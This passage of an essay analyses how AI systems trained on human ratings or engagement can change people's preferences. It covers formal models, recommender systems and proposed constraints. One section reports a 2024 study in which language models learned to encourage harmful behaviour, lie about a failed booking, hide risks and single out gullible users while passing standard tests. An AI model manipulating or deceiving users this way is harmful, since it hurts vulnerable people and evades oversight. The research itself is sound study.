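Both selves prefer that the AI do nothing, by the same margin. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The influenced self's scores are the original self's plus 20, so the AI's incentive to influence the person comes entirely from the level b_e. If the influenced self's life is in fact better by 20 at every step, the AI may be helping the person, but Carroll and colleagues think it should respect what the two selves agree on. An AI that learned the two scales separately would also have no evidence for the 20, and could change someone against the wishes of both selves because of an arbitrary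 choice of zero point.

### Planning further ahead

Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time scoring leads to influence in a fairly broad class of cases if the AI plans far enough ahead. Their theorem covers DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions that meet these conditions:

- The person has two possible cognitive states, original and influenced, and starts in the original one.
- Chance plays no part in what an action leads to.
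- The person becomes influenced only if the AI takes a particular action, in a state that it can reach.
- Once influenced, the person can't change back.

Suppose some policy influences the person and afterwards achieves a long-run average score of r_I per step, as scored by the influenced person. Let r_O be the best long-run average score per step the AI can achieve without ever influencing them, as scored by the original person. If r_I is greater than r_O, every optimal policy influences the person once H is large enough.

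The proof compares the fixed loss from getting someone into the influenced state, which takes a fixed number of steps, with a gain that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps that follow. Bob changes back when the AI does nothing, so he doesn't meet the last condition, but the calculation is similar because the AI can keep influencing him. The theorem also applies to influence that most people would welcome, such as an AI tutor that gives a bored pupil a lasting love of mathematics.

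The difference between the averages is essential. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, influencing the person yields 1 at every step. Leaving them alone yields slightly more than 0 at the first step, then alternates between 2 and 0. Both averages are 1, and however many steps the AI plans for, it should influence the person if that number is odd and leave them alone if it is even.

A longer horizon can also remove the incentive to serve clickbait, which gets a user's attention now but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations and lowers their later scores. An AI that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait to a user who isn't yet disillusioned, while one that looks further ahead will take the lower later scores into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also lets a system discover kinds of influence that take many steps,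 such as building up an addictive habit.

### Scoring by the initial, final or privileged self

If the initial self scores every step, the AI has no incentive to produce a more generous judge. This works for Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if the AI first meets him as a conspiracy theorist, it will show him conspiracy theories forever. If he somehow returns to his natural state and asks it to stop, it will influence him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because influenced Bob will say he wants more of the same. They see a similar risk in a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences once and then train it to satisfy them over long conversations. If the user endorses unhealthy ways of thinking at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

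An AI that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can even change the person into someone who no longer holds them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI could motivate him to, and he will hate being a poet once he is one. Because the initial Derek scores a poet's life highly, the AI makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores every step of that life −10.

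In a more contrived example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the AI makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted. His original self would have scored this result 0, but he now scores it −5 because he is missing his new target and worrying about it. In both cases, the AI does what the initial self's scores reward, and the person is worse off by their own later judgement.

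The final self is the most dangerous of the four to use as a judge, because the AI can shape it before it judges. Even an AI that plans a single step shows Bob conspiracy theories, since influenced Bob scores that step 100 and natural Bob would have scored doing nothing 10. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep her on the diet, so that she ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied.

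For Derek, the best policy under final scoring is to encourage him to write until the last step and then stop. Presumably he then recovers his old ambition and approves of how he lived, but no longer has to live that way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final scoring, because people compare a language model's outputs after reading them. Carroll and colleagues think this could help explain why such models flatter users or hide information from them. A model can get a better rating by improving its answer or by winning over the rater.

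A designer who distrusts all these judges can name one self, θ*, and use its preferences to score every step. If θ* is natural Bob, the AI leaves him alone, even if it first meets him as a conspiracy theorist. θ* can also be someone the person never becomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), for example, refers to what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. This objective is fine if the designer picks the right self, but picking one is the value judgement that the other three rules were meant to avoid. Even choosing well among a person's actual selves may not be enough, since the AI still makes Derek a miserable poet if θ* is his ambitious self.

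### Why a single function does not settle the question

Even if the person's cognitive state counts as part of the state of the world, much as Broome puts the context into the description of an option, the designer still has to choose a judge. The AI then has one reward function, which takes account of the person as well as their surroundings, but every step contains two versions of the person, θ_t before the action and θ_{t+1} after it. When the AI first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the earlier Bob scores this −100 and the later one 100. The most straightforward reading uses the earlier Bob, which amounts to real-time scoring. A designer who rejects that reading has to say who scores the step instead. Carroll and colleagues add that people also care about times when they will have different preferences. Natural Bob has an opinion about what the AI shows him in ten steps' time, even if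 his preferences may have changed by then.

However, Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a scoring rule U(ξ), there is always an ordinary MDP, with one fixed reward function, in which exactly the same policies are best. They redefine the state as the entire history so far and set the reward to 0 at every step except the last, where it equals U(ξ). For real-time scoring, it is enough to add the person's current cognitive state to the state of the world.

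This result supports the 2021 commenter's view that preferences can vary without ruling out a single objective. But it also shows that such an objective is easy to construct, so having one is no achievement. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories three times, this history is worth 100, −300 or 300, depending on whether the rule is real-time, initial or final. Each rule defines a coherent objective, and an AI that maximises any of these objectives satisfies the axioms of expected utility. The two-part proposal requires only coherence, so it doesn't determine which rule to use.

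Carroll and colleagues use the example of Diana to argue that no rule can always pick the right judge from the numbers alone. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores doing nothing 10 and a nudge −100. Energised Diana scores doing nothing −100 and a nudge 100, and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired and won't welcome it. The numbers and transitions are all the same as in Bob's case, but many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, any rule based only on the mathematics must get one of the cases wrong.

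One objection is that the cases don't differ. Diana may have good reason to want some peace, and an AI that nudges her against her will is paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and their argument fails for anyone who thinks the AI should leave both Diana and Bob alone. Another objection is that the numbers omit what makes the cases different, and a fuller model could include it. For example, tired Diana may wish that she felt like exercising, while natural Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. A DR-MDP cannot directly represent such a meta-preference, because R_θ scores what happens in the world and not the change from one θ to another.

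Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete but doubt that designers could include everything that matters, or elicit it from people as scores. The objection seems right, since a model that included meta-preferences would distinguish Bob from Diana. However, someone would first have to decide that meta-preferences are relevant, and they couldn't derive that from the numbers either.

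### Lock-in in a simulated population

Lock-in doesn't require an AI that maximises anything. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, each user has values V, each assistant has a picture M of those values, and the user's social environment has a set of values E that would serve the user best. The environment keeps changing. If we leave out random fluctuations and the influence of other people, the model comes down to two rules:

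M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

The assistant updates its picture of the user at rate λ, and the user learns from experience at rate w. The number α, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength, measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that picture. Because the picture is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls the user towards how they were in the past.

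Suppose the best values shift by a constant amount v at each step. The rules then imply that the user's values eventually trail behind them by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With v = 0.01 and both w and λ at 0.1, a user trails by 0.1 if the assistant has no influence and by 0.3 if α is 0.2. In both cases, the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ, or 0.1. People in this model use an assistant more when its picture is closer to their current values, so the assistant with more influence loses no trust even though its user is three times as far behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

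Their full simulations include sudden shocks and social influence. They conclude that alignment of a fixed strength can keep both individuals and groups from adapting, and that a more adaptive form reduces the risk. These results show what follows from their assumptions, and they depend heavily on two of them. The equations include a pull towards the past, and they treat each environment as having a best set of values, so any delay in adopting those values counts as a loss. Someone who thinks the new norms are worse than the old ones could see the same delay as steadfastness.

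### Language models trained on user ratings

A trained system is better evidence than an equation, because nobody tells it to influence anyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get a thumbs-up from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. In each round the model talked with users, the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and the new version went into the next round. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations of four kinds:

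| Situation | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- |
| A user in a therapy-like conversation wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
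| A user asks about politics in a way that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Several Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model, also became much more harmful.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward encouragement. When only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the descriptions left this out. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference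 between this model and the original.

Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

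These results correspond only partly to Bob's case, because none of them shows a model giving someone a new final preference. The users in the therapy conversations already wanted to do something harmful, and the model got its reward by pandering to that preference. In the booking task, it gave users a false belief. It came closest to changing what people want with the undecided users, but the researchers had specified that users who chose the harmful action would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, a set-up they call unrealistic. All three still count as influence if they change a person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions.

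The experiments also didn't confirm the theorem about long horizons. Conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two steps. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, but this didn't noticeably increase the harm, perhaps because training became unstable. They expect better training methods to make longer-term manipulation more effective, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Real people's opinions and preferences

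Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, or open to different kinds of manipulation. Williams and colleagues argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real users give ratings like the simulated users' ratings. They also point to a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made language models better at misleading real evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. The stakes in that study were lower, and the models changed people's beliefs about an answer.

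Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments in which AI changed people's opinions. In a 2023 experiment, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In a 2025 one, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic facts about the people it was addressing. In a 2024 one, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

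The third experiment is Bob's case in reverse, but it changed a belief, and someone who stops believing in a conspiracy may still want the same things, such as honest officials. Policy views are harder to classify because they combine beliefs about what a policy will do with preferences about the results. A person who turns against a tax may have learned that it raises less money than they thought, or may have come to care less about what the money pays for. The experiments also tested only whether AI could shift opinions, not whether a system that maximises ratings would learn to raise them by changing people.

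An AI may be able to change people's preferences indirectly, by getting them to choose one option over another rather than by arguing for it. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. The same review mentions an experiment that placed automated agents in a network of people, where they encouraged particular pairs to cooperate and cooperation increased overall. The change in behaviour could reflect a new liking for cooperation or better opportunities for it.

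To show that an AI had changed what people want, researchers would have to ask people about their preferences before they used the AI and again some weeks after they stopped. They would also have to correct any false beliefs the AI had given people and check whether the new preferences remained. Finally, they would need a control group that didn't use the AI, because some people in a study by Keswani and colleagues seem to have changed how they made moral decisions within two weeks, with no AI trying to persuade them.

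## Limiting how far the AI may change the person

Designers who can't decide whether natural or influenced Bob should judge an AI can instead limit how far it may change him. Carroll and colleagues examine four objectives that do this. None requires designers to decide which Bob has the better values, but three depend on what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

### Scoring by the selves who would have existed without the AI

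An AI can take its scores from the selves the person would have had without it. At each step, designers estimate how likely the person would have been to be in each cognitive state if the AI had always done nothing. They then weight the scores by those probabilities:

U(ξ) = Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

If Bob starts in his natural state, he would stay in it without the AI, so natural Bob scores every step and the AI leaves him alone. The rule also reduces the lock-in that results when the initial self scores everything. Suppose Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI first meets him, and the AI plans three steps. Left alone, he would return to his natural state after one step, so influenced Bob scores the first step and natural Bob scores the other two. The best plan is to show him conspiracy theories once and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

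However, this works only if the AI keeps to its plan. If it makes a new plan at every step, it finds Bob already influenced each time, shows him one more conspiracy theory and puts off stopping again, so it never stops.

The rule also fails Derek, the reluctant poet. Without the AI he would have kept his ambition and written nothing, so the rule scores every step by the preferences of ambitious Derek, and the AI makes him a poet who hates his life. A sign of this failure would be that the AI's objective stays high while the person's own ratings fall.

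Even when the rule works, it allows no improvement over what would have happened anyway. For example, if someone would have drifted into compulsive gambling, the AI scores outcomes as a compulsive gambler would.

### Forbidding any departure from that course

A stricter objective lets the person score each step as they are at the time, but allows only policies under which their cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In symbols, the AI maximises real-time reward subject to

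P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | policy) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction).

This constraint protects Bob and Derek, because the AI can't make Bob a conspiracy theorist or Derek a poet. But it also forbids a tutor from getting a bored pupil to love mathematics. Cognitive states include beliefs, so read literally, the constraint even forbids answering a question if the answer teaches the person something they wouldn't otherwise have learned. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

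The constraint also has a gap, because it compares only probabilities. Suppose someone has an even chance of taking up running this year. An AI could get them to take it up exactly when a sponsor has shoes to sell, and discourage them otherwise, without changing the overall chance. To detect this, designers would have to check when and why people change, as well as how often.

### Looking one step ahead

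A myopic AI maximises only the person's score for the next step, so it has no reason to accept a lower score now to make the person score more generously later. It leaves natural Bob alone, but it also keeps influenced Bob as he is and still serves clickbait. Myopia also rules out most teaching and therapy, which often require some discomfort before they help.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube picked each video by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. Suppose one video holds a user for ten minutes, after which they leave, while another holds them for two minutes but leads to a session of forty. A system that picks one video at a time by predicted session length will choose the second. Its developers then retrain it on the sessions that its own choices produced, and it picks again with better predictions. Carroll and colleagues point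 out that this cycle is a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. If the predictions become accurate enough, the system ends up behaving like one that plans over the whole session. (Real recommenders have noisier predictions and changing users, so they may not get that far.)

The horizon therefore depends on what the system predicts and how many choices it considers at once. If a supposedly myopic system regularly gives up clicks now for more clicks later, it isn't myopic in the sense that matters here.

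### Changes that every self accepts

The last of the four objectives allows influence if every self the person could become thinks it at least as good as inaction. Carroll and colleagues call such a policy unambiguously desirable. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total that self θ gives to policy π, the condition is

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. This objective needs no common scale, because it compares each self's scores only with that self's other scores. Doubling all of influenced Bob's scores wouldn't change which policies the AI may choose.

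Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could talk Taylor into either career. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but present-day Taylor and both future Taylors agree that remaining stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows the AI to encourage either career but doesn't determine which.

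Bob's selves don't agree on any such improvement. Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy theories at k of three steps. Natural Bob gives this plan

10(3 − k) − 100k = 30 − 110k,

and he gives inaction 30. He therefore rejects every plan in which k is above zero, including plans that leave the matter partly to chance, where k is an average. Influenced Bob would welcome all of them, but he can't overrule natural Bob. Inaction is the only policy left. The same holds for Diana, the tired woman with an AI trainer, because her numbers are identical to Bob's.

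With everyone starting in their original state, the four objectives give these results:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Reader offered clickbait | Diana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score by the selves who would have existed | Left alone | Becomes a poet | Gets clickbait | Left tired |
| Forbid any departure | Left alone | Left alone | Gets ordinary news | Left tired |
| Look one step ahead | Left alone | Becomes a poet | Gets clickbait | Left tired |
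| Require every self's agreement | Left alone | Left alone | Gets ordinary news | Left tired |

None of the four objectives in the table would lead a trainer to nudge Diana, so if a trainer should nudge her, all four are too cautious in her case.

Requiring agreement isn't always cautious enough, though. In the example of the man who drinks too little water, the requirement lets the AI make him anxious about dehydration. Carroll and colleagues find this result hard to assess.

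Another problem is that a self counts if some policy could produce it, even if nobody intends to use that policy. An AI with more ways of changing people can produce more selves, and each of them has a veto. A very capable AI might therefore be allowed to do almost nothing, because some self it could produce would object to almost any action. If designers respond by leaving out the strangest selves, they are again deciding whose values count.

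### What counts as doing nothing

Three of these objectives need a definition of inaction. For a trainer that sends messages, it could mean sending none. For news feeds and other recommender systems, researchers have used several baselines, including chronological order, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform. The choice of baseline affects the measured influence. Suppose 20% of people would become angrier about politics with no platform, 30% with a chronological feed and 45% with a new recommender. The new recommender's influence is then 25 percentage points compared with no platform, but 15 compared with the chronological feed.

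The agreement rule can also preserve existing harm if the baseline is badly chosen. Suppose Bob's existing feed shows conspiracy theories half the time, and the designers treat keeping it as inaction. Over three steps, natural Bob scores this feed at 30 − 110 × 1.5 = −135, and influenced Bob scores it at −300 + 200 × 1.5 = 0. Natural Bob vetoes any policy that shows more conspiracy theories than this, and influenced Bob vetoes any policy that shows fewer, so the AI must keep showing them half the time.

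Inaction also means different things at different times. Before a lonely person starts using a companion chatbot, inaction means living without it. After a year of daily conversations, it means the chatbot suddenly goes silent, which may change the person a great deal. Carroll and colleagues still find the concept useful for theory, and they add that designers should be more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. That seems right, but the formulas still need a definition of inaction.

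### Penalising shifts in preferences

Designers can penalize an AI for influencing people's preferences without forbidding it to do so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to recommenders. The researchers use records of what users saw and clicked to train a model of how preferences respond to content. The model then predicts how a new recommender would change users before anyone deploys it. Designers decide which shifts count as safe, for example those that would occur without the system's interference, and train the recommender to earn engagement while keeping users' preference shifts close to the safe ones.

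In the paper's simulations, the model accurately predicted users' preferences and how they would respond to new recommenders. Recommenders trained with the penalty avoided manipulating users and still generated engagement. But the users were simulated, and the method assumed that their clicks were noisily rational. If real users click on things they regret, the model may penalise the wrong changes.

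The size of the penalty matters too, as Bob's case shows. Suppose an AI with real-time scoring pays a penalty p for every step that Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns 100H − 200 before penalties, and doing nothing earns 10H. He begins H − 1 of the steps as a conspiracy theorist, so influence pays if

90H − 200 > p(H − 1).

With p at 80, the AI leaves Bob alone if it plans twelve steps or fewer ahead and converts him if it plans thirteen. With p at 90 or more, it leaves him alone however far ahead it plans. A one-time penalty for converting him wouldn't guarantee this, because the gains from converting him would outweigh the penalty in a long enough plan. But the designers could find the threshold of 90 only because they knew both Bobs' scores on a common scale.

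The starting point for measuring shifts also matters. If designers allow a small shift every month, measured from where the person was at the start of that month, sixty small shifts can add up to a very large one. To notice the total change, designers would have to keep the original measurements and compare users with people who never used the system.

### How an assistant can hold people back

Penalising all movement away from a person's current preferences would have the opposite problem. People change without AI, so an assistant that keeps them as they were also influences them. Tomašev and colleagues explore this across a whole population in their July 2026 model, in which an assistant pulls its user towards a slightly outdated picture of the user's values.

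Their main simulations have 1,000 users, each with an assistant, and run for 10,000 steps. A list of 60 numbers represents each user's values, with 40 numbers for society as a whole and 20 for local communities. At each step, users explore at random, move towards their neighbours' values, learn from their surroundings and are influenced by their assistant. The surroundings drift slowly, and in some runs they also change suddenly.

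Slow drift alone does little harm in this model. With the default settings, drift in one direction leaves a user 0.08 units behind the best values, compared with 0.04 if the assistant has no influence. Under the model's utility formula, the larger lag reduces the user's utility by only about 1% of the maximum.

Sudden changes do more damage. In one run, norms shifted by 1.5 units at step 30, and users with strongly influential assistants (an alignment strength of 0.5) stayed far behind the new norms for the rest of the 150 steps. They also kept using their assistants, another instance of the trust trap. Users with weakly influential assistants (0.1) recovered quickly.

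The first group, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as trapped, is only slow to catch up in the simplest version of the equations. With the default learning rates and steady surroundings, the remaining gap eventually halves about every 14 steps with no influence, every 32 at an influence strength of 0.1, and every 89 at 0.5. They would all catch up in the end unless another change came first.

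An assistant that updates its picture of the user faster does much less harm. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant's influence weakens while the user is far from the best values and recovers once they catch up:

dα/dt = −ηα‖V − E‖² + κ(α_target − α)

α is the alignment strength, V is the user's values, E is the best values for the surroundings, and η and κ set how fast the assistant's influence weakens and recovers, respectively. In simulations, temporarily weakening the influence frees the user to adapt. But unless the assistant also updates its picture faster, it pulls the user back toward the old picture once its influence returns.

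The formula uses E, but no assistant knows the best values for its user. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need indirect signals. They also acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. In a society that was becoming crueller, the adaptive version would stop reminding people of their old values just when reminders would be most useful.

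In the model, if institutions follow people's values, assistants that slow changes in those values also slow changes in the institutions. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, society changes at half its natural speed when assistants have no influence, and at a third of its natural speed when the assistants' influence equals their update rate.

The other effect is a loss of diversity. Suppose two linked people live in surroundings where the best values are +1 and −1. If the pull between them is as strong as their own learning, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3. A stronger pull brings both closer to 0, which suits neither person's surroundings. Personal assistants don't change this result, because their pull vanishes once the surroundings stop changing and the assistants' pictures catch up. But in an extension of the model, assistants that all follow one developer's set of values pull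 everyone towards the same centre, even without strong social ties.

Designers would not detect any of these problems from usage figures, and flattery makes the figures even less informative. With the model's default settings, a gap of 0.5 between a user's values and the assistant's picture of them lowers the probability of use to about 29%. If flattery hides 80% of the effect, the probability stays at about 78%. Designers would learn more by checking whether the assistant's users respond to new circumstances more slowly than other people do.

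### Learning that the AI cannot steer

An AI that is still learning what someone wants can also change its objective by influencing what it learns. An agent that follows its current values while learning new ones has a reason to manipulate the learning, a problem Stuart Armstrong analysed in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015).

Suppose an AI must ask someone once whether to supply apples or Doritos from then on. It can supply Doritos well, for a score of 10, but apples only badly, for a score of 4. The person has an 80% chance of choosing apples in the morning, but only a 30% chance late at night. The expected score is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 if the AI asks in the morning and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 if it asks at night. To maximize its expected score, the AI asks at night, which makes the person more likely to choose Doritos, even though the AI tells no lies and then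 does what the person said.

Armstrong's remedy is to make the AI indifferent to which values it ends up with. In the example, designers could add 6 points whenever the answer is apples, so that both answers are worth 10. The AI then gains nothing by waiting until night. But it also gains nothing by choosing a good time to ask, or by stopping someone else from tampering with the answer.

In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, from 2020, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues define two stronger conditions. A learning process is "unriggable" if the AI can't change, on average, which reward function it will learn:

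E[R | π] = E[R | π′] for any two policies π and π′.

The learning process in the fruit example is riggable, because the AI can raise the chance of learning "Doritos" from 20% to 70% by asking later. A process is "uninfluenceable" if it only uncovers facts about the world that determine the reward function. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse also holds if the range of possible worlds is rich enough. Without these conditions, an AI may steer its learning, refuse to learn, or even choose actions that are worse under every reward function it considers possible.

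A person's preferences can serve as such a fact only if the AI's actions can't change them. Designers could use what the person wanted last Monday, or what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. The first option is scoring by the initial self and the second is scoring by the selves who would have existed, so they have the same problems as those methods. Derek's AI could learn his ambition perfectly, without steering anything, and still make him miserable. Designers can test for steering by varying when and how the AI asks its questions and checking whether it favours the conditions that lead to easier goals.

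### Staying close to familiar states

Steiner, who would use several reasonable models of a person, also advises being conservative about pushing the world into unfamiliar states. The models fit the data on ordinary life, so they mostly give similar predictions there, but in unfamiliar states their predictions can differ as much as those of his ten models of someone's taste in food. In that example, a cautious AI would not serve a meal that the models rate very differently until it had learned more.

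This guards well against strange outcomes that score highly only because a model is wrong, and disagreement between models gives some warning of them. But it doesn't protect Bob, because an AI can change someone for the worse without creating anything unfamiliar. The world already contains many conspiracy theorists, flattered users and people who gamble too much.

The caution also works against people who want something new. Transhuman life is about as unfamiliar as a state can be, so the AI would refuse to move a person there even if all of that person's selves wanted to go. It could proceed in small, reversible steps and learn from each one, but each step might change the person who judges the next.

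### Legitimate and illegitimate change

All these designs try to limit change, whether or not it is the right kind of change. In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that some ways of changing them are legitimate while others are not. It would therefore be a mistake for an AI to freeze people's values, or to treat every new value as equally good evidence of what to do.

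On Ammann's account, the legitimacy of a change in someone's values depends on how it happens, especially on whether the process leaves them able to determine their own values. Someone who starts going to the opera hoping to learn to love it can notice how the change is going, talk to friends about it and stop going. A recruit whose sect cuts them off from their family loses the means to reconsider. Both may end up equally devoted, so the size of the change and their later satisfaction don't distinguish the two cases.

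However, the process can be hard to judge from the outside. Armstrong raises the case of a ten-minute conversation that amounts to brainwashing. Nobody uses force, and the person may have agreed to talk. People normally consider conversation one of the best ways to change someone's mind, but they rely on human speakers being unable to search through millions of possible conversations for the one that works. A rule that permits persuasion and forbids coercion would allow this conversation. A better test might be whether the conversation would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If so, the reasons in it probably weren't what persuaded the person.

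*Constructive Alignment*, which Kanwal and Tran presented at a workshop in January 2026 and posted online in July, sets out conditions for how a person's values develop. This development should remain coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on adequate information and reasoning, bounded to guard against manipulation, and empowering under uncertainty. The aim is to govern how values form over the long term, not only to satisfy the person's current preferences.

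Kanwal and Tran support this by pointing out that societies already shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and health services try to make people want to stop smoking. Medical ethics distinguishes a patient's autonomous preferences from those that coercion or illness has produced.

The five conditions distinguish Bob from Diana better than their scores do. Conspiracy theories probably leave Bob with worse information. Exercise gives Diana energy, and she may endorse the nudge on calm reflection. But the conditions can conflict. Parenthood can change people's values abruptly, and so less coherently, yet most people wouldn't call the change illegitimate. Someone who slowly comes to accept an oppressive society may change coherently and sincerely endorse the result, which again raises the worry about adaptive preferences.

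An endorsement test must also specify who has to approve a change and when. Approval after a nudge is too weak a test if the nudge produced it, so Pettigrew would require approval both before and after. Carroll and colleagues generalise this to require approval from every self the person could become. This stricter test also excludes changes that people can't appreciate until they have happened, so designers who want to allow some of those changes have to accept some risk of manipulation.

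### Replacing preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid the problem by giving AI systems a target other than preferences. They argue that preferences are only rough signs of people's values, norms and reasons. For example, when raters compare two answers from a language model, they are mostly judging which answer is better for an assistant to give, not reporting what they want for themselves. They therefore propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role and that are negotiated by the people it affects.

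This has an advantage in the cases of Bob and Diana. The standards for a news service forbid misleading readers, whatever score an influenced reader would give. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging clients who don't feel like exercising. An AI that followed these standards could treat Bob and Diana differently even though their numbers match, without deciding which of their selves was the real one.

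*Full-Stack Alignment*, a December 2025 paper by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, extends the idea to institutions. An AI that perfectly serves a company can still do harm if the company's goals conflict with what other people value, so the paper proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together. It argues that utility functions and preference rankings can't achieve this because they don't separate lasting values from passing wants. It recommends replacing them with "thick models of value", which record more about what a value is, how it fits into social life and how it applies to new situations.

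AI companies already use written principles to some extent. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, which compares clear rules with judgement. Rules are predictable but can fail in unforeseen situations, while judgement can adapt. For example, a rule against changing users' opinions would stop an assistant from correcting a false belief, but an assistant that uses its judgement must have some idea of which corrections are proper.

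So these approaches still need a standard for which changes in people are acceptable. A tutor's role permits making a pupil love mathematics, but it is less clear whether it permits making the pupil love mathematics more than they love their friends. A thick model of value may show that someone's new religious commitment is lasting and important to them, but a sect can produce lasting commitments too. The AI can also influence the standards themselves. If people negotiate the rules for assistants after years of talking to assistants, those conversations will have partly shaped their views on what an assistant may do to them.

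Designers can draw on long experience of how people in familiar roles, such as teachers, doctors and friends, can abuse their influence. But no such experience exists for an AI that moves people into environments where nobody has lived.
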